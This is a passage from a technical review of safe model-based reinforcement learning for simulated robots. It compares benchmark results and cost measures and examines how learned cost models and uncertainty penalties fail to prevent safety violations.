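Even with a looser cost limit of 25, the model-free methods all earned less reward than SPOWL on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, PointButton1, the best of them slightly exceeded SPOWL's reward, but with a cost of 54. Five million steps is a short run for model-free methods, though, and they might have improved with more training.

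*PIGDreamer* (2025) reports some of the lowest costs for camera images at a useful level of reward. Its agent extends Dreamer with extra information during training, such as the simulator's full state, but the trained policy uses only the camera. At 4 million steps, it had a reward of 13.6 and a cost of 0.73 on PointGoal2, 17.3 and 0.43 on CarGoal1, and 11.4 and 0.83 with the race car. None of these tasks has moving obstacles. Training took 28% longer than SafeDreamer's, and the method needs a simulator or extra sensors to supply the additional information.

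The shielding paper *RECREG*, from October 2026, compares four agents on PointGoal1. DreamerV3 earned a reward of 22.2 with a violation rate of 5.6%. An augmented Lagrangian version earned 19.1 with a rate of 1.1%. The two shielded agents had the lowest rates: AMBS earned 16.7 with 0.4%, and the paper's own method earned 17.3 with 0.5%. The two shields are too close to rank because their violation rates differed by less than they varied between runs.

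No agent leads on every task and every kind of input. SPOWL's results with sensor readings are among the strongest, but it can't use camera images, so its scores don't show whether it is better than PIGDreamer.

### Are the comparisons fair?

SafeDreamer's advantage over LAMBDA depends on several choices Huang and colleagues made. They cut the other agents' budget from 25 to 2, since otherwise much of the advantage could have come from SafeDreamer's stricter target. But they kept LAMBDA's published starting values for the multiplier and the penalty, although As and colleagues advise tuning these first on a new safety task. They did change how long LAMBDA repeats each action and found that this helped.

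Latyshev and colleagues' results show that a stricter cost limit can make a method perform much worse. They ran the Lagrangian version of PPO with limits of 25 and 2. With the lower limit, reward fell on six of the seven tasks and was zero under both limits on the seventh. Cost rose on PointGoal2, PointPush1 and PointButton1, for example from 33.6 to 43.7 on PointButton1. A high cost under a limit of 2 therefore doesn't show what the same method could achieve with better settings.

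BSRP-Lag also adds up the cost estimates that LAMBDA averages, which makes the shared limit of 2 about 15 times stricter for BSRP-Lag. This is a legitimate part of its design, but some of the 94.3% may come from the stricter limit rather than a better world model. In the team's own tests, lowering BSRP-Lag's limit brought its cost closer to zero and tended to reduce its reward.

The percentage itself may be misleading. The standard way to combine costs across tasks, as As and colleagues set it out, is

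normalised cost = max(0, cost − limit) / (cost of unconstrained PPO − limit).

This counts only the cost above the limit, so episode costs of 1 and 23 both score 0 when the limit is 25. Huang and colleagues write that they normalised their results in the standard way. If they used this formula, the 94.3% reduction is in the cost above 2, not the total cost. For example, if LAMBDA had a cost of 10 and SafeDreamer 2.5, the excess would fall by 94%, from 8 to 0.5, but the total cost would fall by only 75%.

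SafeDreamer's results also can't be compared with LAMBDA's original ones, because Huang and colleagues rearranged the cameras and gave the agents both forward and rear views. The robot therefore had less need to remember what was behind it. Their image comparison is still fair, since all the agents in it had the same views, but those agents could see more of their surroundings than the ones in LAMBDA's own paper.

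In the tasks with sensor readings, SafeDreamer changed the state description to make the dynamics easier to learn, as several earlier teams had done. It also calculated cost from its reconstruction of the readings instead of using its learned cost model. This is possible only if the rule for what counts as unsafe is known and the readings contain everything the rule needs. The low costs in these tasks are therefore evidence that SafeDreamer predicts sensor readings well, but not that it can learn what is dangerous.

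SPOWL's comparison has the opposite bias, because Latyshev and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on proprioception and lidar, while its strongest published results are with images. On PointGoal1, SafeDreamer had a cost of 10.3 in their tests, while the version with sensor readings in the SafeDreamer paper had a cost of nearly zero. The different state description could explain much of this gap. Both papers report that SafeDreamer can reach very low costs, and their results differ mainly in how much reward it earns while doing so.

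The same algorithm can give very different results in different implementations. Ji and colleagues compared their version of FOCOPS, a model-free method, with the original. On CarButton1, theirs had a cost of about 30 and the original about 150, although the original also had a far higher reward. For CPO on PointGoal1, three implementations had costs of about 28, 50 and 51. A twofold difference between numbers from separate papers may therefore come entirely from the implementations rather than the methods.

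### Cost during training

The largest reductions apply to finished policies. The next table compares SPOWL with TD-MPC2 at the end of training and over the whole run.

| Task | Reduction in final episode cost | Reduction in cost during training | SPOWL's cost per 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 97% | 74% | 13.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 97% | 83% | 28.0 |
| PointPush1 | 95% | 71% | 10.3 |
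| PointButton1 | 95% | 78% | 26.9 |
| CarGoal1 | 98% | 80% | 11.3 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 99.6% | 57% | 28.6 |
| AntGoal1 | 97% | 60% | 27.5 |

On four of the seven tasks, SPOWL's average cost during training was above the usual budget of 25 per 1,000 steps. With Doggo, about 143,000 of the 5 million training steps were unsafe. The finished policy, at a cost of 0.3 per episode, would take roughly 480,000 episodes to reach that many.

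SafeDreamer had a lower cost rate than SPOWL on five of the seven tasks, but it also earned much less reward, and a robot can avoid accidents by hardly moving. Its training costs of 7 to 26 per 1,000 steps were still well above the zero or near-zero costs of many of its final policies.

LAMBDA shows the same pattern, exceeding 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 during training on five of its six tasks, although all six final policies met the budget. On average across the tasks, its training was slightly less safe per step than that of the two model-free Lagrangian methods.

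LAMBDA's advantage was that it needed fewer training steps. On PointGoal1, it had about 34,000 unsafe steps in a million steps of training. The normalised scores imply that TRPO-Lagrangian's rate of unsafe steps was about 0.029. If that rate covers its full 10 million steps, it had around 285,000 unsafe steps, more than eight times as many. The total matters more than the rate to an engineer who has to repair the robot after each accident.

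These agents all start without a safe policy, unlike SOOPER, which met its constraint throughout training.

### Averages and worst episodes

None of the three standard measures shows how bad the worst episode was, since the same average can come from many mild episodes or a few terrible ones. A count of unsafe steps also doesn't distinguish brushing against a vase from driving into it at full speed.

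A method can meet its cost limit on average and still produce policies that break it. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a cost of 23.3 ± 11.4 for one of its agents on a Safety-Gymnasium task with a limit of 25. If 11.4 is the standard deviation between training runs, a run one standard deviation above the average has a cost of 34.7, so a user who trains one robot might well get a policy that exceeds the limit. Single episodes can vary even more. In the Saute RL driving experiment, the PID method's 99th percentile was about six times its mean.

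Younger instead counts the share of episodes with any violation and ends each episode at the first one. A low average cost does not guarantee that this share is low. If every unsafe step costs 1, an average of 0.43 guarantees only that at most 43% of episodes contain a violation. In Younger's main comparison, the convex planner had violations in 21% of episodes when it started from a sampled plan, and CEM and MPPI each had them in 25%. An agent with an average cost of 0.43 could therefore have violations in a smaller or larger share of episodes than all three. SPOWL's average costs are 1 or more on six of its seven tasks, which is too high to put any limit on this share.

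Episodes without a violation can be rare in these environments. Of the 3,442 recorded trajectories that Younger used to train his PointGoal2 models, only 329 lasted the full 1,000 steps without a violation. On PointGoal1, his convex planner failed in 57% of episodes when he required no extra margin around hazards and in 7% when he required a margin of 0.5 metres. Its return was highest, at 1.9, with a margin of 0.1 metres, and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 metres.

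There are also too few test episodes to reliably reveal rare, serious accidents. LAMBDA's and SafeDreamer's scores come from ten test episodes in each of five training runs. If each episode had a 1% chance of a serious accident, 50 episodes would contain none about 61% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%, a team would need about 300 test episodes without a serious accident.

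## Which dangers do learned cost models miss?

The designer of PointGoal1 assigned no cost to touching a vase, but PointGoal2 counts it as a violation. An agent may drive into a vase in either task because its cost model predicts a cost of 0, but that prediction is wrong only in PointGoal2.

Wang and colleagues distinguish these two failures. In the first, the specification omits a hazard, so the agent can cause harm even if it predicts every physical outcome correctly. In the second, the specification includes the hazard, but the agent underestimates its cost.

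A designer can often tell whether the agent underestimates a hazard or the cost specification omits it by comparing predicted costs with recorded ones. If the agent underestimates the hazard, recorded costs are higher than predicted costs. If the specification omits it, both are 0, and people notice the problem only if they watch the robot or find damage, such as a broken vase. More data can correct an underestimate but not an omission, because every new record of the omitted hazard also has a cost of 0. To correct an omission, the designer has to add the missing cost and relabel the old records.

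### Wrong costs and wrong futures

An agent can underestimate a cost because its cost model mislabels a dangerous state, or because its dynamics model never predicts that state. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* gives an exact formula that separates the two errors. Its agent, CA-MAMBA, controls a team and trains on 14-step imagined rollouts. For any policy,

real cost − imagined cost = sum over t of γ^t × (B_c(t) + γ × B_V(t)).

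B_c(t) is the average error in the predicted cost of step t. B_V(t) is the average error from predicting the wrong next state, measured by its effect on the predicted cost of the remaining steps. Both averages cover the situations the real system reaches.

Suppose a robot is about to hit a wall, but its dynamics model predicts that it will stop in time. Every imagined state is safe, so the imagined cost is 0. The cost model would label the collision correctly, so B_c is 0 and the whole error comes from B_V.

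The paper tested CA-MAMBA in StarCraft battles, where losing a unit has a cost, and on simulated robots that incur a cost for exceeding a speed limit. Imagined cost was lower than real cost in 17 of 18 training runs. It was 33% too low in one battle setting and 35% too low with one of the robots. In that battle setting, the cost model's average error on recorded data was under 1% of the real cost. Missed losses and false alarms can cancel out in such an average, but most of the shortfall probably came from imagined battles going better than real ones. An engineer who tested only the cost model could easily miss the problem.

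A designer might want to leave a safety margin for these errors. If the cost of a step lies between 0 and 1, the paper's margin is

13.1 × ε_c + 83.2 × ε_P,

where ε_c limits the average error in predicted cost and ε_P limits the average error in next-state probabilities. The largest possible discounted cost over 14 steps is about 13.1, so the margin is useless once ε_P exceeds 0.16. The recorded data gave no useful limit on ε_P.

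CA-MAMBA therefore updates its Lagrange multiplier from the recorded cost of real episodes. In battles of eight units against eight with a cost limit of 0, the average cost was 2.05, compared with 2.49 when the multiplier was updated from imagined cost. The team won 95% of battles either way. Each version was run three times, with standard deviations of about 0.4, so the difference in cost could be due to chance. Without a penalty on cost, the average cost was 5.28 and the team won 63% of battles.

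### A multiplier can't correct a cost of zero

A multiplier based on recorded costs can compensate for predictions that are too low, but it has no effect if the predicted cost is zero. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* shows this in a one-step problem with a cost budget of zero.

| Action | Reward | Real cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

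The agent picks the action with the highest reward minus λ times predicted cost. The safe action scores 0. The unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a predicted cost of 0, so it scores 1 whatever λ is. Each time the agent takes the unsafe action, it records a cost of 1, which raises λ. With a step size of 0.1, λ reaches 100 after 1,000 violations, but the agent still chooses the unsafe action.

Now suppose the model predicts a cost of 0.01 for the unsafe action. That action is worth 1 − 0.01λ, which falls below 0 once λ exceeds 100, so the agent switches to the safe action after about 1,000 violations. CA-MAMBA could correct this error much sooner, because it rescales differences in predicted cost to a standard size before each policy update. But rescaling doesn't help when the predicted costs of the two actions are the same.

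A multiplier based on imagined cost would never rise here, but one based on recorded cost at least gives a warning. If that multiplier keeps rising while the recorded cost stays the same, the cost model may be missing a hazard.

The example assumes the cost model never changes. In practice, each violation gives the agent a labelled example of the event it failed to predict. Retraining should correct the prediction, unless such events are too rare to affect training much or the model's input doesn't distinguish them from safe ones.

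### Rare events

If a hazard occurs once in 1,000 steps, a cost model that always predicts zero cost is 99.9% accurate but misses every hazard. A model that catches nine out of ten hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe steps is far more useful, but its accuracy is only 99.0%.

Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of unsafe states that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged states that are unsafe. The useless model has a recall of 0, while the useful one has a recall of 90% and a precision of about 8%, or about 11 false alarms for each unsafe state it flags.

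Rare events also give the model little to learn from. LAMBDA trains on batches of 1,600 recorded steps. If each step independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, a fifth of the batches would contain no unsafe step. Real violations usually last several steps, so even more batches would contain none.

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) shows how long a cost model can take to learn. Its agent, ITES, steers a four-legged robot through a C-shaped maze, where every step too close to a wall adds 1 to the safety cost. The robot senses its own position and joints but not the walls, so the cost model must learn from experience which positions are dangerous. After 30,000 random steps, the model identified 20% to 30% of the hazardous states. It needed about 500,000 steps, or 1,000 full-length episodes, to become competent.

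Gorbov and colleagues measured competence with the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. A model that finds a quarter of the hazards without false alarms has an F1 score of 0.4. Their test data came from random actions, so the score is weak evidence of competence in parts of the maze that only a trained robot reaches.

To counter the imbalance, ITES trains its cost model on a balanced mix of safe and unsafe states, while LAMBDA gives unsafe examples more weight. The ITES robot reached its goal in 88% of test episodes with an average safety cost of 15.2, within the limit of 25. The standard deviation across five runs was 17.3, so at least one run may have exceeded the limit. The ablations test other parts of the agent, so they don't show how much the balancing helped.

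Reweighting also changes what the model's output means. If unsafe examples have weight w, the best prediction for a state with a true probability p of being unsafe is

wp / (wp + 1 − p).

When the true probability p is 0.001 and w = 999, the output is 0.5. With the same w, an output of 0.99 corresponds to a true probability of about 9%. The outputs still rank states correctly, but a planner that adds them up will greatly overestimate the total cost, and even small false costs can make it reject every plan. A designer who needs realistic totals can convert the outputs back to probabilities by inverting the formula.

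Rare rewards cause a similar problem. In a version of PointGoal1 that gives a reward only at the goal, SafeDreamer earned 0.5 and ITES 8.64. Gorbov and colleagues attribute SafeDreamer's low result to its reward model, which had too few examples of success.

### Hazards out of view

Some hazards can't be predicted from what the robot observes. Suppose a robot often drives past a large box, and on one trip in ten there is a hole behind it. If the camera image and the robot's memory are the same on every trip, the best possible prediction is a 10% chance of falling into the hole, no matter how many recordings from that camera the model is trained on. That prediction is correct on average, but it doesn't tell the robot which trips are dangerous. If the designer counts a state as unsafe only when the predicted probability of a fall is above 50%, the predicted cost is 0 on every trip.

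Wang and colleagues describe state aliasing, in which different physical situations have the same internal representation. As and colleagues traced LAMBDA's failure on PointPush1 to the box hiding the target. The failure shows how much a hidden object can matter, but it is only indirect evidence about hidden hazards because the agent still stayed within its cost budget.

Safety Gym's simulated lidar detects objects through obstacles, unlike a real robot's lidar, which can't detect what is behind a solid box. Low costs in tasks with the simulated lidar are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would cope with hidden hazards on a real robot.

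A recurrent world model can retain a hole's position after the robot turns away. But that memory can become outdated, such as when someone moves a pallet into an aisle that was clear when the robot last looked. More cameras, as in the SafeDreamer experiments, reduce the problem. The extra information PIGDreamer uses in training can teach the agent to make better use of its camera, but the deployed robot still can't detect a hole that neither its camera nor its memory gives any sign of.

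### Details lost in the latent state

A world model can also lose a visible hazard when it compresses an image into a latent state. A hazard that covers ten pixels of a 64 by 64 colour image accounts for only 30 of the image's 12,288 numbers, or 0.24%, so the model can leave it out and still reconstruct the image almost perfectly. Training the model to predict reward may not help, since the hazard may not affect reward.

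SafeDreamer and CA-MAMBA therefore train their world models to also predict cost. This makes the latent state more likely to include information about hazards, but the effect may be weak when violations are rare. For a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 steps, a model that always predicts a probability of 0.001 has an average prediction loss of about 0.008. Perfect hazard predictions would reduce the total training loss by at most that amount, so changing the encoder to improve other predictions can often reduce the loss more.

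Besides the effect of reconstruction, Huang and colleagues found that the size of the latent state greatly affected how far SafeDreamer could reduce cost. They concluded that the agent becomes safer when its world model predicts safety-related states accurately. They also attributed Safe SLAC's failure to reduce cost below a certain level to inaccuracies in its world model.

Reconstruction probably helps because the model can learn what a hazard looks like even if the robot never violates a constraint. A robot that safely passes a hole 1,000 times records a cost of 0 each time, but the images still show the hole. A larger latent state has more room for such details.

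Reconstructing observations may also use much of the model's capacity on irrelevant backgrounds. Wang and colleagues cite two studies, RePo and Policy-shaped Prediction, in which visual distractions made agents worse at their tasks, though neither measured safety. Reconstruction may be unnecessary when the observations are simple sensor readings. SPOWL reached low costs with a world model based on TD-MPC2, which doesn't reconstruct its observations.

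### Models that predict success for failing actions

A model may represent a scene well and still predict the same outcome for every action. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found this problem in released world models for robots that handle objects. They call a model failure-insensitive if its predictions don't distinguish actions that succeed from actions that fail in the same situation.

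For models that predict a value for each action sequence, optimism is the share of failing sequences with a predicted value above 0.5. The value gap is the average predicted value of successful sequences minus that of failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen failure, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Xu and colleagues give a simple proof that ordinary training data can cause this. If the recordings contain only one action for each situation, then for any model that uses both the situation and the action, there is another that ignores the action and fits the data equally well. For example, if a robot always grips a cup firmly in the recordings, a model can predict a successful lift from the image alone. Nothing in the data shows that a weak grip would drop the cup.

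The experiments measured task success rather than safety cost, but the argument applies to cost models too. If a robot always brakes near the stairs in the recordings, a cost model can fit the data perfectly by treating that area as safe at any speed. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that a dataset can include many examples of a scene but few outcomes for a particular action there.

To repair the models, Xu and colleagues developed CureWM:

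1. Take a recording of a successful attempt.
2. Keep its first actions but change the later ones, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early. Make several versions with larger and larger changes.
3. Carry out each version in a simulator or on a robot, and record whether it succeeds.
4. Train the world model further on both the failures and the successes, together with the original data.

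The table compares CureWM with the same amount of extra training on the original data alone. The test had 484 failing and 1,196 successful sequences from the LIBERO-Goal simulation benchmark.

| Measure | Original data only | CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 79.6% | 30.2% |
| Value gap | 0.003 | 0.282 |
| AUROC | 0.495 | 0.743 |
| Successes wrongly predicted to fail | 31.0% | 38.0% |

The CureWM figures come from the training run with the best optimism score out of four. Optimism averaged 38% across the four runs. The test was also fairly easy, since only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations missing from the original training data.

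The kind of failure in the training data mattered more than the number. The value gap was 0.124 for a model trained on 140 failures made this way and 0.014 for a model trained on 140 failures from a robot's own attempts. The two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures, which may explain part of the difference. Repeating the failures in the original data left optimism at 78.3%. Balancing a dataset by repeating its few unsafe examples may therefore do little to teach a model which actions cause harm.

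A model can become less optimistic simply by predicting failure too often. When Xu and colleagues labelled every altered sequence as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded, the average value of successful test sequences fell to 0.147. On LIBERO-10, another set of tasks, optimism was 2.5% with or without CureWM, but the model also predicted failure for 99% of successful sequences. Likewise, a cost model that flags every state as unsafe would have perfect recall but be useless for planning.

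The repair also worked on a real robot arm that picked up and placed a cup. These models predict video, so the team counted a prediction as optimistic if it was closer to a recorded success than to the actual failure. Over two tests, 10 of 30 predictions were optimistic with CureWM, compared with 27 of 30 with extra training on successes alone. Three people judged predicted videos of 15 failing attempts from the first test, without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, 8 of the 15 looked successful before the repair and none did afterwards.

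Better predictions did not improve the robots' task performance. In RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, one repair raised a model's AUROC from 0.634 to 0.839, but the robot opened a drawer in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 28 before. With another repair, it succeeded in only 17. Using the repaired predictions to choose the best of several proposed actions did not clearly help either. CureWM may therefore be more useful for detecting failures than for planning, and nobody has shown that it reduces safety violations.

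### Safer agents collect fewer examples of danger

A cost model, like a safety critic, gets fewer violations to learn from as the agent becomes safer. On PointGoal1, SPOWL's final policy took unsafe steps about a ninth as often as the agent did on average during training. SafeDreamer's final cost of 0.04 in Car-Racing amounts to one unsafe step in 25 episodes.

If the agent discards old data, its cost model may gradually get worse at predicting which situations are unsafe. The agent could then act less cautiously and have accidents again. Storing unsafe examples separately, as Liu and colleagues do, helps prevent this. But most of those examples come from early in training, when the robot controlled its movements poorly and had seen little of its environment. A robot that later learns to drive fast can encounter dangers that those examples don't cover.

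Shields can make the data misleading as well as scarce. Suppose a policy proposes driving into a wall and the shield brakes instead. If the agent records the proposed action with the safe outcome, its dynamics model will learn that driving towards the wall is harmless. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the proposed action from the one the robot took. The dynamics model must be trained on the action taken. Recovery RL deliberately trains its task policy on the proposed action, so an agent that trains both a dynamics model and such a policy should record both actions.

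A low violation count is also weak evidence that the cost model still works. A robot that stays away from the stairs can have no violations even if its model can no longer detect the danger of falling. The designer can check the model by measuring its recall on a fixed set of unsafe recordings that the agent never trains on.

Someone has to produce those recordings, plus more for training. Xu and colleagues used 90 failed attempts on the real arm for the cup task, which is acceptable when the worst outcome is a dropped cup but would not be for collisions with pedestrians. Designers can simulate or stage such accidents instead, but the cost model may then miss real ones that look different.

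## Does penalising model uncertainty prevent violations?

A penalty on model uncertainty prevents violations if the model is most uncertain about the plans whose cost it underestimates. This seems to be true in some tasks, where the penalty greatly reduces violations, but in at least one task it isn't, and the penalty is useless or even harmful. Agents need some protection of this kind because a planner tends to choose the plans that its cost model gets wrong.

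### Why search finds the worst errors

Suppose a planner compares 500 plans that all have a true cost of 5. Its predictions are right on average, with independent Gaussian errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the 500 predictions will be about 2, three standard deviations below the truth, so the planner picks that plan and then incurs a cost of 5. With 10 plans the gap between predicted and true cost would be about 1.5, and with 10,000 about 3.9. Searching more plans makes the chosen plan look safer, but its true cost is still 5.

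Plans that share most of their actions usually share much of their error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected gap for 500 plans halves to about 1.5 standard deviations. If the correlation is perfect, selection adds nothing to the gap and the planner ranks the plans correctly, but it may still exceed its budget because every prediction is wrong by the same amount.

Constrained planners usually choose by reward among the plans that pass the cost test. If reward is unrelated to cost, choosing this way reduces the underestimation of cost. With a limit of 4, about 79 of the 500 plans pass by luck, and their predicted costs are on average 1.5 too low.

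But dangerous plans often have higher rewards. Suppose 100 of the 500 plans take a shortcut with a true cost of 6, and the limit is still 4. A shortcut passes only if the model underestimates its cost by at least two standard deviations, which happens for 2.3% of them. There is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 passes, and the planner then chooses it because of its higher reward. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) treats this as a case of the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006. Even if every cost estimate is unbiased, the options that pass a cost test are disproportionately the ones whose costs were underestimated.

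Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured the effect outside reinforcement learning. An optimiser searched for the cheapest settings for a simulated chemical plant, using a learned model of a production requirement and a safety margin from conformal calibration. The margin covered the model's error for about 90% or more of random settings, but in the worst run it covered the error for only 17% of the settings the optimiser chose. In almost every run, the margin covered the error more often for settings that were just as close to the limit but that the optimiser had not chosen, so closeness to the limit doesn't explain the drop in coverage.

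A larger margin may not help, as a simplified version of their proof shows. Suppose a design consists of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1. The real rule is u + v ≤ 1, but the learned rule omits u, leaving v ≤ 1. A margin of 0.9 tightens the learned rule to v ≤ 0.1 and covers the error for 90% of random designs. Maximising both numbers under the tightened rule gives u = 1 and v = 0.1, which breaks the real rule. A margin of 0.99 gives u = 1 and v = 0.01, which still breaks it.

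### Adding uncertainty to the predicted cost

The usual remedy is to replace the predicted cost of each step with

c(s, a) + κ × u(s, a),

where u measures the model's uncertainty, often by ensemble disagreement, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose plan A has a predicted cost of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while plan B has a predicted cost of 2 and an uncertainty of 3. With κ = 1, A scores 3.5 and B scores 5, so only A meets a limit of 4.

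If the uncertainty estimate u equals the standard deviation of the prediction error, a penalty weight of κ = 3 roughly offsets the error in the lowest of 500 independent cost predictions. If every plan is equally uncertain, the penalty has the same effect as lowering the cost budget.

SOOPER adds a penalty of this form. LAMBDA and the robust cross-entropy planner instead use the highest cost predicted by any of their models. The highest of five normally distributed estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean, so using the highest is roughly like setting κ = 1.16.

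Either kind of caution can keep the agent away from places where it most needs data. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the worst-case cost over sampled models, but also requires the agent's policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty. When no policy can satisfy both requirements, the agent has little left to explore safely.

### CAP: a penalty that adjusts itself

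Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive the penalty from a bound on the true cost. For any policy,

true cost ≤ expected sum over t of γ^t × (c(s_t, a_t) + γβ × u(s_t, a_t)),

where the expectation is over rollouts in the learned model. Here u must be at least as large as the model's error in predicting the next state, and β is an upper limit on the long-run cost from any state. A policy that keeps the right-hand side within the budget also meets the budget in reality.

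For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that a suitable penalty is

u(s, a) = √( |S| × ln(4|S||A|/δ) / (8n) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is how often the agent has tried action a in state s. The bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A slightly larger u covers every policy the agent uses during training.

This penalty is far too large to use. In a grid of 64 cells with four moves, at 95% confidence, u falls below 1, the largest possible error, only after 80 tries of a move in a cell. It takes about 794,000 tries to reach 0.01. Even then, with γ = 0.99 and costs of up to 1 per step, β is 100 and the penalty is 0.99 per step, nearly as much as a certain violation. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no policy that meets such a strict constraint.

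Their method, CAP, therefore uses a simpler measure of uncertainty, such as 1/√n, and adjusts its weight after each real episode:

new κ = max(0, κ + α(J_c − d)),

where J_c is the recorded cost, d is the budget and α is a step size. Suppose the budget is 25, κ is 1 and α is 0.01. A plan with a predicted cost of 15 and a total uncertainty of 9 scores 24 and passes. If the next episode costs 45, κ rises to 1.2, and the same plan scores 25.8 and fails.

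The rule has the same form as a Lagrange multiplier update, but κ sets how heavily the agent penalises uncertainty in its predictions, whereas a multiplier sets how much reward the agent will give up to reduce cost. Adjusting κ also removes the guarantee, because κ may fall below the value the bound requires and rises only after the agent has exceeded its budget.

Ma and colleagues first tested CAP on 100 random grids, with 30 rounds of training on each. With the uncertainty penalty, no policy exceeded the budget. Without it, about 10 of the 30 policies did, and reward was only 1% higher.

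In two harder tasks, CAP planned with the constrained cross-entropy method. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner whose cost is its speed. The limit, 152, is half the speed of a runner trained without constraints. In Car-Racing the limit is 0, so a single skid breaks it. The table compares the adaptive weight with fixed ones. Each run had 100 training episodes in HalfCheetah and 200 in Car-Racing.

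| Weight κ | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | Episodes over limit | Car-Racing reward | Car-Racing cost | Episodes over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |

With an adaptive penalty weight κ, HalfCheetah exceeded its limit in 98% fewer episodes than without a penalty and lost 8% of its reward. In Car-Racing, violations halved and reward fell by 19%. A fixed weight of 1 led to fewer violations than the adaptive weight in both tasks, but it reduced reward by 25% in HalfCheetah and 71% in Car-Racing. The versions differ only in κ, so these results are good evidence that the penalty reduced violations in these tasks. The main advantage of adapting κ is that the designer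 doesn't have to guess its value.

The uncertainty measure u differs between the two tasks. In Car-Racing, it is the disagreement between five networks about the next latent state. In HalfCheetah, it is the largest spread that any one network predicts for the next state, which mostly reflects the outcome's predicted randomness. The HalfCheetah result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of penalising disagreement.

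### LAMBDA's comparison with averaging

The evidence from LAMBDA is harder to interpret because the comparison removed two features at once. As and colleagues tested a version that averaged LAMBDA's five models, without its pessimism about cost or its optimism about reward. This version was less safe than LAMBDA, earned less reward and failed to learn PointButton1. Losing the optimism could have lowered the reward by worsening exploration, and the comparison doesn't show how much of LAMBDA's safety came from pessimism alone.

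The pendulum and cart-pole tests of ActSafe, in which only the cautious version explored without safety cost, are more direct evidence.

### A task where the penalty failed

Zhaohui Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, studied a robot that crosses a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. Its lidar measures distances of up to 5 metres but not how the obstacles move. At every step, a planner samples 50 sequences of 10 actions and looks for the lowest value of

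distance to the goal + λ × risk,

plus a small charge for large actions. Wang kept the world model and planner fixed and compared four measures of risk:

- Model uncertainty is the variation among the model's predictions of the next state.
- The collision predictor is a small network trained on about 50,000 recorded steps, each labelled by whether a collision followed.
- Time to collision is the number of steps until the predicted distance to an obstacle falls below 0.4 metres.
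- Minimum lidar distance is the shortest predicted distance to an obstacle anywhere along the plan.

The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

| Penalty weight λ | Model uncertainty | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Minimum lidar distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

The uncertainty penalty clearly didn't reduce collisions, but the evidence that it increased them is weaker. Collisions rose from 52 to 68 with the penalty, and if the two sets of episodes were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. Wang used the same starting positions and obstacles for every measure, which allows a more sensitive test, but reports one only for uncertainty against the collision predictor.

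The penalty failed because the model was uncertain in the wrong places. Over about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was 0.108. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles, 0.04 in open space and −0.06 near moving obstacles. Once the robot has observed a moving obstacle, the model predicts it confidently. In open areas with little training data, small errors affect the model's predictions more. Wang argues that the penalty therefore pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps. However, a correlation of −0.06 is close to zero, so it better explains why the penalty didn't help than why collisions rose.

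This workshop paper tests the risk measures in only one simulated two-dimensional task. Wang restricts the claim to settings where the robot observes only part of the situation and costs change abruptly, and says uncertainty penalties make more sense in fully observed tasks with smooth dynamics. The 1% collision rate also depends on geometry that the designer supplied. The planner calculates distances from the robot's predicted positions to the obstacles' currently observed positions, so it would miss a hazard such as a slippery floor.

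A more important difference from CAP's experiment is that Wang's planner has no term for collisions other than the uncertainty penalty, so it ignores them at λ = 0. The penalty therefore had to replace a cost model, whereas CAP and LAMBDA use uncertainty to make one more cautious. The collision predictor is a cost model, and its success shows that predicting cost works better than penalising uncertainty alone. Wang did not test the predictor and the uncertainty penalty together.

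### When does disagreement track errors in cost?

Disagreement can signal an underestimated cost only if it is high where the model's predictions are wrong and those errors affect cost.

Singh (2026) tested the first condition on a world model for a four-legged robot in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*. Disagreement between the ensemble's networks ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but was far too small. The true error was within one standard deviation of the ensemble's spread only 4.6% of the time, against 68% for a well-scaled estimate. One reason is that the software feeds every network the ensemble's average prediction at each step, so their differences can't build up. Letting each network continue from its own predictions raised the figure to 33%.

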